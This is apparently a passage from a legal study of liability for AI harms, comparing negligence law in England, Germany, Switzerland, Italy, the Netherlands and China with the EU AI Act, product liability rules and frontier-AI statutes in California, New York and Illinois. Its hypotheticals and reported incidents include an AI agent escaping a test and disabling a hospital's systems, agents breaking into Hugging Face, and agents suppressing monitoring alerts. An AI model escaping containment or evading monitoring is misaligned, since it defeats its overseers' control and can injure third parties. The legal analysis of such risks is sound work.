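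A similar problem arises when a developer uses an internal model to watch its public chatbots for signs of misuse. If the monitor misses a cyberattack, the victim's product liability claim could depend on whether the monitor was part of the product that customers bought. In a negligence claim, the court could ask whether the company had monitored its chatbots with reasonable care.

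## How does the duty work outside the United States?

Even without a special law on AI, courts in England, Germany, Switzerland, Italy, the Netherlands and China can make a company pay for an injury caused by its own carelessness. These countries differ mainly in how easily a claimant can apply the rule to a new kind of danger, and in who has to prove whether the company was careful.

An American developer cannot avoid these rules by staying in California. Courts in the European Union normally apply the law of the country where the damage happened, and English courts do much the same. If a model trained in San Francisco injures a stranger in Munich, a German court would usually decide the claim under German law.

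Two hypothetical cases make the legal systems easier to compare. In the first, a developer's agent escapes during a test and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because her doctors cannot see her records. In the second, the developer publishes the model's weights, and a criminal uses his copy to attack the hospital, with the same result.

### England: reasoning from earlier cases

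The leading modern English case on the duty of care arose from an arrest in Huddersfield in July 2008. Police officers tried to seize a suspected drug dealer on a shopping street while Elizabeth Robinson, aged 76, was within a yard of him. He resisted and backed into her, and the struggling men fell on top of her. The trial judge found the officers careless but thought the police were immune from such claims. The Court of Appeal held that the officers owed her no duty because it would not be "fair, just and reasonable" to impose one.

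That phrase comes from *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990). Lower courts had read the case as requiring every negligence claim to show that the damage was foreseeable, that the parties were in a sufficiently close relationship, and that a duty was fair. In the UK Supreme Court's *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), Lord Reed called that reading mistaken. Earlier cases have already settled that drivers owe a duty to other road users and manufacturers to consumers, so a judge has no reason to ask again whether those duties are fair. Judges consider fairness only in novel types of case, and even then they develop the law in small steps, by analogy with decided cases.

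English courts once tried an approach close to section 7 of the American Restatement. Under *Anns v Merton London Borough Council* (1978), foreseeable harm created a provisional duty, and the court then considered whether policy reasons justified restricting it. Judges struggled to contain the resulting claims for financial loss and against public authorities, and abandoned the approach. A claimant with a novel case in England therefore has to find a convincing analogy with decided cases, whereas in Iowa the developer being sued has to justify an exemption from the duty.

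The gap is narrower for physical injury. Mrs Robinson won because the police, like anyone else, must take care not to cause foreseeable injury by their own acts. The officers had started the struggle, so their fault was more than a failure to stop the suspect, whom the Court of Appeal had thought responsible. The patient's family could similarly argue that the developer started the test. The criminal's attack is harder to fit within *Robinson*, because the developer did nothing to the hospital itself.

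The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, uses the example of a household robot. Its makers have tested it rigorously and followed every standard, but it injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can tell whether it mistook the child for rubbish. The makers could argue that the injury was unforeseeable, but the Law Commission answers that the exact mechanism need not be foreseeable, and that a robot sharing a home with an infant might obviously hurt it somehow. Abungu proposed much the same for American courts. The makers could still win by showing that they had taken every reasonable precaution.

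The paper acknowledges that this reasoning has an awkward consequence. If people expect AI to do unexpected things, every injury it causes may count as foreseeable, and foreseeability would no longer exclude any claim. Courts would then decide most cases on whether the defendant breached its duty.

The paper is less definite about who owes the duty. If a hospital uses a diagnostic tool that one company built on another company's model, the hospital probably owes its patients a duty, but it is unclear whether the model's developer does too. The Law Commission did not propose reforms. It pointed out that a "liability gap", where nobody has to pay for a harm, is not always a defect, since the law already leaves many injuries uncompensated.

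### The English Legal Statement on AI

No English court appears to have decided a negligence claim over harm caused by AI. Lawyers instead look to *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. The taskforce is a group of lawyers and academics chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos. Its statement does not bind any court, though the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026). Matthew Lavy, who drafted the statement with Munden and colleagues, told the Law Gazette that they had deliberately avoided saying what the law should be.

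The drafters see no conceptual obstacle to applying negligence to AI. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, they think it "highly likely" that a developer or an organisation using a system would be liable for harm the system causes when it acts autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. On that view, the family of the patient killed by the escaped agent has a strong claim.

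They are much more cautious about general-purpose models that other people put to use. Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the statement, reports the group's view in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*. The developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, but the developer of the underlying model usually will not be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. As A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains, people can use such a model in so many ways that a claimant may struggle to show that any particular use was foreseeable.

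This reasoning protects a developer whose model someone adapts for an obscure purpose. It is weak in cases of hacking or biological weapons, because the leading developers test specifically for those dangers and publish the results. If a claimant need only show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, as the Law Commission says, a long list of possible uses should not help the developer much.

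For deliberate misuse, the drafters would hold a developer liable only if the AI was "obviously dangerous" or the developer failed to use a power to prevent the misuse when it should have. The second condition suits a model on the company's own servers, where staff can close an account. A company that publishes its model's weights gives up that power, so if a court looked only at the moment of the attack, the company would face less liability for choosing a less controllable form of release. It would be better for the court to also consider the decision to publish, which was the company's last chance to prevent the misuse.

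The statement compares a developer to a knife maker, who knows that some customers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage. There is also some authority for a wider duty in *Begum v Maran* (2021), which concerned a ship sold for scrap. Its sellers allegedly knew that it would probably end up in Bangladesh's dangerous shipbreaking yards, where a worker then fell to his death. The Court of Appeal thought it arguable that the London company involved in the sale owed him a duty because it had created a source of danger, but did not decide whether it did. A victim of AI misuse could cite the case, but the shipbreaking workers were a much smaller and more predictable group than everyone a hacker might attack, and English judges dislike duties to an indeterminate class.

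One part of the statement might discourage careful conduct, because it suggests that an application developer who has sent updates to deal with risks may be more likely to owe a duty. A&O Shearman thinks that the fear of a claim over missing updates will outweigh any temptation to stop sending them. That is probably right for a company that expects to owe a duty anyway, but a small developer that has given its software away might be legally better off sending none.

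English law also does not treat a model as an employee, because an employer's vicarious liability depends on a wrong by another legal person. But some duties cannot be delegated, so a public hospital may have to pay if a diagnostic tool injures a patient, even if the hospital chose and used the tool carefully. It would then have to recover the money from the developer. Strict product liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a robot. The Law Commission is reviewing that limit.

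The claimant normally has to prove breach and causation. Judges can draw inferences against a company that failed to keep records, and in some cases they accept as enough proof that a breach materially contributed to the damage. But in its response to the consultation, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) worried that a court might treat a system's learned behaviour as a new cause that breaks the link between its developers' decisions and the harm, leaving injured people without redress. California has banned defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy in this way, but England has no similar statute.

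### Germany: safety duties for whoever creates a danger

Under section 823(1) of the German Civil Code, anyone who deliberately or carelessly, and unlawfully, injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or a similar right must pay for the damage. The section does not specify when someone must act against a danger before it hurts anybody, so judges had to work that out. In 1902 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, considered a case in which a rotten tree on a public road had fallen and damaged someone's property. The following year it considered one in which somebody had slipped on an icy public stairway.

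The courts developed *Verkehrspflichten*, or safety duties, from such cases. Whoever creates a source of danger, or lets one continue within their control, must take the necessary and reasonable precautions to protect others. They need not prevent every conceivable accident, only take the precautions a prudent person would consider sufficient to protect the people likely to be affected.

These duties are closer to section 7 of the Restatement than English law is, because the claimant can base the duty on the danger itself. A developer that trains a model to hack has created a source of danger and must contain it. The patient's family could easily establish a duty, and the main dispute would be whether the sandbox was good enough. German courts can also require people to guard a dangerous thing against deliberate misuse by others, so the criminal's act would not automatically defeat the second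 claim. The family would have to show that publishing the weights was careless, given how likely such attacks were and what precautions were reasonable.

German courts require manufacturers to take care over a product's design, production and instructions, and to keep monitoring it after sale. In a 1986 case, a rider had died on a Honda motorcycle fitted with another firm's handlebar fairing, which made it unstable at speed. The Federal Court of Justice held that a manufacturer's duty to monitor could extend to accessories that other companies make for its product. If courts applied that duty to AI, a developer would have to monitor how other firms adapt and connect its model, and warn them of dangerous combinations. The developer of an open-weight model could still monitor and warn, although it could not withdraw copies already released.

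Manufacturers also carry part of the burden of proof. In 1968 the same court heard a claim by a poultry farmer who lost more than 4,000 chickens because a vaccine against fowl pest contained live virus. She could not know what had happened in the manufacturer's laboratory. The court decided that once a claimant proves that a defective product caused the damage, the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault. That rule would greatly help someone injured by an opaque model, but the claimant would still have to prove a defect, and a single bad answer might not prove one.

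German lawyers disagree about whether AI needs more than this. In 2022 the civil law section of the Deutscher Juristentag, a congress of German lawyers, called for strict liability for operators of autonomous digital systems that are as dangerous to people and property as cars and aircraft. Its model was the rule that makes the keeper of a car liable without fault. In *Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2023), the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, a working group of the state justice ministries, argued instead that AI's typical features mainly make it harder to find and prove the cause of an accident, and do less to increase the potential for harm. It therefore preferred to make proof easier.

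That diagnosis fits an opaque system that misreads X-rays, but it applies much less well to a model that can find and exploit software weaknesses, because that capability itself increases the potential harm. The working group had also welcomed a European proposal to make claims easier to prove in AI cases, but the European Commission has since dropped it.

No known German ruling applies the safety duties to an injury caused by a frontier model. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI liable for infringing copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised. It held the company responsible for the output, rather than the users who wrote the prompts. Copyright has its own rules, so the ruling is only weak evidence of how German courts would decide a safety claim.

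### Switzerland: an unwritten rule about danger

Swiss courts have a principle called the *Gefahrensatz*, or danger rule, which is not written in any statute. Under it, anyone who creates or maintains a dangerous situation must take the measures needed to prevent harm. Lawyers dispute its legal effect, so it may not settle what duty AI companies have, even though it seems to cover them.

Under article 41 of the Swiss Code of Obligations, a claimant must prove damage, causation, fault and unlawfulness. An injury to somebody's body or property is unlawful in itself, so the family of the patient killed by the escaped agent doesn't need the danger rule to show unlawfulness, though the rule would help them if the developer described its fault as a failure to act. A financial loss is unlawful only if the defendant broke a rule meant to protect people from that kind of loss. The prevailing view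 is that the danger rule is not such a rule, so the customer defrauded by Ramakrishnan's sales agent would probably be no better off suing the careless developer in Switzerland than in New York.

Article 55 may matter more in practice. It makes a business liable for damage its staff cause in their work unless the business proves that it took all the care the circumstances required. In 1984 the Federal Supreme Court applied this to the maker of a concrete manhole frame that injured a worker when one of its lifting loops gave way. The court required the maker to carry out proper final checks, and to choose a safer design if checks could not reliably find a defect. By that reasoning, if an AI company cannot test its model thoroughly, that would be a reason for it to build or release something else.

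Braun Binder, Burri and colleagues (2021), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, named liability as one of five areas where the Swiss legislature should consider acting. Thouvenin and Volz (2024), in *Ein Rechtsrahmen für den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Schweiz*, think that Swiss law needs changes so that people harmed by AI can claim successfully. There is no known Swiss ruling on injury caused by a frontier model.

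### Italy: proving that every suitable measure was taken

Italian law reverses the burden of proof for a company whose activity a court considers dangerous. Under Article 2050 of the Civil Code, anyone who harms another person through an activity that is dangerous by its nature or because of the means used must pay unless they prove that they took every suitable measure to avoid the harm. The claimant has to prove the damage and its connection with the activity, but not carelessness.

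Article 2050 lies between negligence and strict liability. The company has a defence, unlike an American firm that blasts with explosives, but following the regulations is generally not enough to establish it. If the article applied to a chatbot, the company would lose unless it produced its own records of how often the chatbot fails.

Article 2050 of Italy's civil code doesn't list dangerous activities, so judges can add new ones. They have applied it to gas cylinders and to medicines made from infected blood products. In 2009 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, treated making and selling tobacco as dangerous. That decision matters for open-weight models because American courts usually refuse to apply their strict liability rule to someone who only sells a dangerous thing. Until 2018, Italy's privacy code also applied article 2050 to damage caused by processing personal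 data, so the rule has already covered an activity that poses no physical danger.

No Italian court is known to have classed the development or release of a frontier model as dangerous. The case for doing so would be strongest for the escaped agent. A company that tests hacking abilities with the safeguards removed is using dangerous means, and its own risk ratings would be evidence of that. It would then have to show that it had taken every suitable measure, even though the agent escaped. The company could say that nobody knew a better way to contain such an agent. The family could answer that, in that case, the suitable measure was to run the test on machines with no outside connection.

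An ordinary chatbot is a weaker candidate, since hundreds of millions of people use one every week without injury and courts look for a risk well above normal. In the case of the criminal's copy, the company would argue that his act was the real cause of the death. That defence is much less persuasive if the developer had predicted that kind of attack.

Italy may settle part of this through legislation. Its September 2025 AI law authorised the government to write rules protecting people harmed by AI, including rules on the burden of proof.

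### The Netherlands: a cellar hatch in a café

Dutch law has a general article on wrongful acts, and courts use a 1965 ruling to decide when creating a danger is wrongful. In that case, a man delivering Coca-Cola to an Amsterdam café left the cellar hatch open, and a customer fell in. The Supreme Court considered how likely people were to be inattentive, how likely an accident was if they were, how serious the consequences could be, and how burdensome precautions would have been. Lawyers call these the *Kelderluik* factors, after the Dutch word for cellar hatch.

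Three of the four factors match the Hand formula. The fourth makes explicit that whoever creates a danger must expect others to be inattentive. This fits AI well, because people tend to trust fluent answers and stop checking them. In a 2004 case about a woman injured by the blast from a jet engine beside a Caribbean airport, the same court held that a warning is sufficient only if it can be expected to make people avoid the danger. A small line saying that a chatbot can make mistakes might therefore not help its provider much. No known Dutch ruling applies the factors to an injury caused by a frontier model.

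### China: fault for chatbots, strict liability for dangerous operations

Article 1165 of the Chinese Civil Code makes a person who through fault harms another's civil rights or interests liable for the damage. The claimant must prove fault unless a statute presumes it. Under article 1236, anyone whose highly dangerous operations harm others is liable without fault. The articles that follow name nuclear facilities, aircraft, explosives, highly toxic substances, high-voltage electricity and similar physical hazards. Article 1236 is general enough for a judge to apply it to an AI agent that can attack a hospital, but these examples suggest a narrower reading, and no court is known to have applied it that way.

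Chinese courts have said more than most about the care that generative AI providers owe. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a company whose website produced images resembling Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court found that the company had not taken reasonable care because it gave rights holders no way to complain, did not warn users against infringement and did not label the images as AI-generated. The company had to pay 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400. Although the claim concerned copyright, the court identified precautions the company had failed to take, as a court would in an ordinary negligence case.

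The Hangzhou Internet Court later ruled on a chatbot's false statements, in a decision it publicised in January 2026. The chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university campus. When he objected, it repeated the claim and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the provider. The court held that the promise did not bind the company, since an AI cannot make legal commitments of its own. It also classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault under article 1165.

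The court held that a provider must strictly screen out content the law prohibits, but that for ordinary mistakes it need only warn users clearly and adopt the usual technical measures to improve accuracy. The company had done so, and the user had not proved that the error caused him any loss. This standard is fairly clear, but it depends on what the industry usually does, and Learned Hand refused to let the tug owners rely on their trade's habits. The stakes in the Hangzhou case were also so low that it may not show how a Chinese court would treat a chatbot that encouraged a child to kill himself.

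### The six systems compared

The table sets out the general rules for claims between strangers. It leaves out special product liability statutes.

| Country | What triggers liability | Fault | Who must prove it | Harms covered | Rulings on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Carelessness where earlier cases recognise a duty, or by close analogy with them | Required | Claimant | Injury and property damage; financial loss only in narrow cases | None known in negligence |
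| Germany | Breach of a safety duty by whoever creates or controls a danger | Required | Claimant, but a manufacturer must disprove fault once a defect is shown | Injury, property damage and similar rights; not purely financial loss | Copyright (Munich, 2025); none known on safety duties |
| Switzerland | Careless and unlawful harm; the danger rule mainly helps with failures to act | Required | Claimant; a business must prove its care when its staff caused the harm | Injury and property damage; financial loss only if a protective rule was broken | None known |
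| Italy (article 2050) | Harm from an activity dangerous by nature or means | Presumed | Company must prove it took every suitable measure | Injury, property damage and other unjust harm | None known classing frontier AI as dangerous |
| Netherlands | Creating a danger without the precautions the *Kelderluik* factors call for | Required | Claimant | Injury and property damage; financial loss if the broken rule protects against it | None known on injury by a frontier model |
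| China (article 1165) | Careless harm to civil rights or interests | Required | Claimant, unless a statute presumes fault | Personal and property rights and interests | Copyright (Guangzhou, 2024); false information (Hangzhou, publicised 2026) |
| China (article 1236) | Harm from highly dangerous operations | Not required | Nobody; claimant proves damage and causation | Mainly injury and property damage | None known |

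## How do statutory duties for high-risk products differ from the general duty?

A statute can require a company to take specific precautions before it sells a product, and can let an official stop the sale. Under the general duty of care, the company must decide for itself what reasonable care requires, and a court normally reviews that decision only after somebody gets hurt. The AI statutes passed by late 2026 use some of these stronger powers, but they mostly require developers to assess and disclose their risks, and leave compensation to other laws.

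### Medical devices and nuclear plants

In the early 1970s, American companies could sell most medical devices without showing regulators that they were safe. The Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, was sold this way, and doctors later linked it to serious infections and several deaths. Thousands of women sued. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sort devices into three classes by risk.

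The riskiest class of medical devices includes replacement heart valves and implanted defibrillators. Before selling one, the maker must normally get the FDA's approval by giving it reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Most other devices that need a review go through a quicker one, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The US Supreme Court noted in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full approval and 20 on the quicker review. The maker of an approved device also has to report deaths and serious injuries, and needs the FDA's permission for changes that affect safety. The permission requirement works less well for software, which companies update constantly, so since 2022 the FDA has been able to approve a plan of future changes in advance.

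All these duties apply only to products with a medical purpose. A general-purpose chatbot that answers questions about medicines usually falls outside them, even though ChatGPT allegedly gave Bowen Wan a schedule for stopping her seizure medication. The general duty instead depends on whether the risk is foreseeable, whatever the company calls its product.

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States, and the commission posts its own inspectors at the plants. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The commission could act even though the operators had injured nobody and there were no grounds to sue for damages in negligence.

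The Price-Anderson Act, the compulsory insurance scheme that Henson would copy for AI, requires about $500 million of coverage for each large reactor site. Operators' shared contributions, up to roughly $160 million per reactor, bring the total to about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to handle any loss above that. The scheme also covers other companies that might be liable, such as the supplier of a faulty valve, so victims need not work out which company caused the accident. No AI statute requires developers to carry such insurance.

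In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explains when each approach works better. Liability works better where companies know more about their risks than officials do, and where accidents are rare enough that dealing with them one at a time is cheaper than regulating. Regulation works better where a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, or could escape suit because victims cannot trace the harm to it. Frontier developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, but they could cause losses far beyond their assets, and the victim of a hacker may never learn which model the hacker used. Shavell's conditions therefore point towards using both for frontier AI.

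### High-risk AI systems in Europe

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats some AI systems much as older European laws treat lifts and toys. A system can be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as screening job applicants, assessing people's credit, running critical infrastructure and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. It can also be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an outside check under EU safety law, as many medical devices do, or a safety part of such a product.

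The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. It must design the system so that people can oversee it and so that its accuracy and cybersecurity suit its purpose. Before sale, the provider must complete an assessment showing that the system meets these requirements, and many Annex III providers may carry out this assessment themselves. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and generally keep the logs for at least six months.

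A careful company might do most of this anyway. But in a negligence case, missing logs matter only if someone suffers an injury and the lack of logs helps explain it. Under the Act, an authority can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the missing logs alone. The authority can also have an unsafe system taken off the market.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but companies lacked many of the technical standards they were supposed to follow. An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that older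 safety laws cover.

Suppose that in early 2027 a hospital's triage system puts a patient with a heart attack at the back of the queue, and he dies. Such systems are listed in Annex III, but the provider does not yet owe the Act's high-risk duties, so the patient's family must rely on the general duty and on product liability. Even in 2028, with those duties in force, the Act would let the family complain to an authority but would not give them compensation.

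The National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the Omnibus also bans more uses of AI and expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Device makers' obligations may still change, because the Omnibus includes what SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* calls a "sector-specific relief mechanism".

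### Models with systemic risk

The duties for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so the AI Act has separate rules for these models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the model's training data, and give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems.

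Further duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate others. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks (Article 55 is reproduced in Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024). The provider must also track and report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For models released before that date, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

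The duty to "assess and mitigate" is nearly as open as "take reasonable care", but a code of practice published in July 2025 spells it out in more exact terms than a jury has in a negligence case. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer writes a framework with risk levels it will not exceed, tests each model against them and sends the AI Office a report before release. The code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents: two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as stolen weights, and ten for a death.

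Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* explains that providers may use the code to demonstrate compliance until official European standards exist, while a provider that does not follow the code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta therefore has the same duties as OpenAI but must demonstrate compliance without relying on the code.

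Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with powers that an injured person does not have. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's application is least certain inside the laboratory. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and offers that system to others or puts it into service. An exception for purely internal use does not extend to models with systemic risk. However, the Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the internal research model that broke into Hugging Face during a test might have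 fallen outside it. The Commission could answer that article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's "development", but that argument is easier to make about a model the company later releases. By contrast, Hugging Face can rely on the general duty without showing that OpenAI released the model.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed statutes specifically for frontier developers. California's came first, and the other two copied much of it. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that threshold is ten times the European figure. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

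California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it adopts, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The company must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and report on internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

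These duties concern catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or the equivalent of certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A chatbot encouraging one teenager to kill himself falls far outside that definition, but Judge Conway found that the general duty could cover it.

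A precise definition can also exclude large events. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but they physically injured nobody, so the break-in probably did not qualify on that ground. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents that OpenAI found suppressing monitoring alerts during internal use fit this description more closely, but someone would still have to show that they materially increased catastrophic risk.

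New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and signed negotiated changes to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the changes cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under the text of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* on Public.Law, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement identifying itself and paying its share of the costs. California has no such requirement.

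Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

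| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing a disclosure statement | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
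| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

In California and Illinois, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. This goes further than the general duty, which requires a warning only in some circumstances.

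The main weakness of all three statutes is that developers largely set their own standards, so a company with a vague framework has less to comply with than one with a strict framework. Illinois's auditors check whether the developer followed its framework and the Act's other requirements, but they do not have to decide whether the framework was good enough. If a company removed a pledge to pause from its framework, SB 53 would only require it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In a negligence case, the jury could still consider whether a reasonable company would have paused.

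California's penalties are also small. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of revenue, while a 3% European fine would be $600 million. But a company could be penalized for many separate violations, and it might fear the publicity more than the fine.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 was also more ambitious at first. According to the California Assembly's analysis, amendments made to meet opponents' concerns dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The final Act mostly requires disclosure, and its opening findings acknowledge that safety will also depend on developers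 "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

With revenue and computing thresholds, a company can know in advance whether the law applies to it, but under a general standard it can never be sure. However, a small company below those thresholds could build a dangerous model by copying abilities from a larger one, which takes much less computing, and it would already owe the general duty. According to the same findings, models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks.

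### Europe's new product liability rules

The statutes above regulate how companies behave, while Europe's product liability law determines when they owe compensation. Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 directive written with physical goods in mind. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. A chatbot released in 2025 therefore stays under the old rules unless its developer changes it so much that it counts as a new product. Courts will have to decide how much change is enough.

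The new directive defines products to include software, whether it runs on a customer's computer or the supplier's servers, and its preamble says that this includes AI systems. This largely settles whether an AI system is a product, a question Judge Conway had to work out in the Character.AI case. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed and supplied outside a business, and American product liability probably also excludes non-commercial releases.

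A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning after sale and the needs of the people it is meant for. The maker is liable even if it was careful, but it has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Countries may remove that defence. A developer could argue that nobody knows how to predict every output of a large model, but the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and the developer may have known about that kind of failure for years.

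A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose, if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal or foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can have the court presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

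These rules come close to Ramakrishnan's proposal that a clear malfunction should be enough to get a negligence case to a jury, but they go further in one respect, since the claimant does not have to show carelessness. They also add a consequence that the AI Act itself leaves out. If a company neglected the Act's safety requirements, an injured person may find it easier to prove a defect.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a teenager diagnosed with a psychological illness after a chatbot's sexual advances could claim where American courts might refuse. It also covers damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. But only individuals can claim, and the directive does not cover purely financial loss, so neither Hugging Face nor Ramakrishnan's defrauded customer could use it.

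It is also unclear how far the directive covers bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours rather than minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper. The new directive also excludes pure information, such as the content of an e-book. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its maker would argue that the answer was information, and the reader would argue that the software that produced it was a defective product. The reader has the better argument, since a developer trains and tests the software to give sound answers, but the court has not ruled on the question.

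The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have applied to fault-based claims, so it could have helped people whose losses product liability does not cover, such as someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system. Courts could have ordered providers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's output. Critics argued that the proposal overlapped with the new product rules and added to the burden on companies. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement.

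The proposal would still have required claimants to prove fault, so its loss matters less than it might seem. Its disclosure rule might have mattered most against frontier developers, whose test results are private and hard to obtain through many European courts. Without that rule, a victim of AI fraud in Germany or Italy depends on national rules about proof.

### The two kinds of duty compared

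The table separates American licensing statutes from AI statutes because the AI statutes have borrowed only part of the licensing approach. Europe's product liability rules have their own column because they are statutory but injured people enforce them.

| | General duty of care | US device and nuclear statutes | AI statutes in the EU and three US states | EU Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
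| Who is bound | Anyone whose conduct creates a risk | Device makers and reactor operators | Providers and users of high-risk systems; developers of large models | Makers of products and components, importers and sometimes sellers |
| What triggers it | Foreseeable risk of injury | A medical purpose; running a reactor | A listed use, or computing power and revenue above a threshold | A defective product that causes damage |
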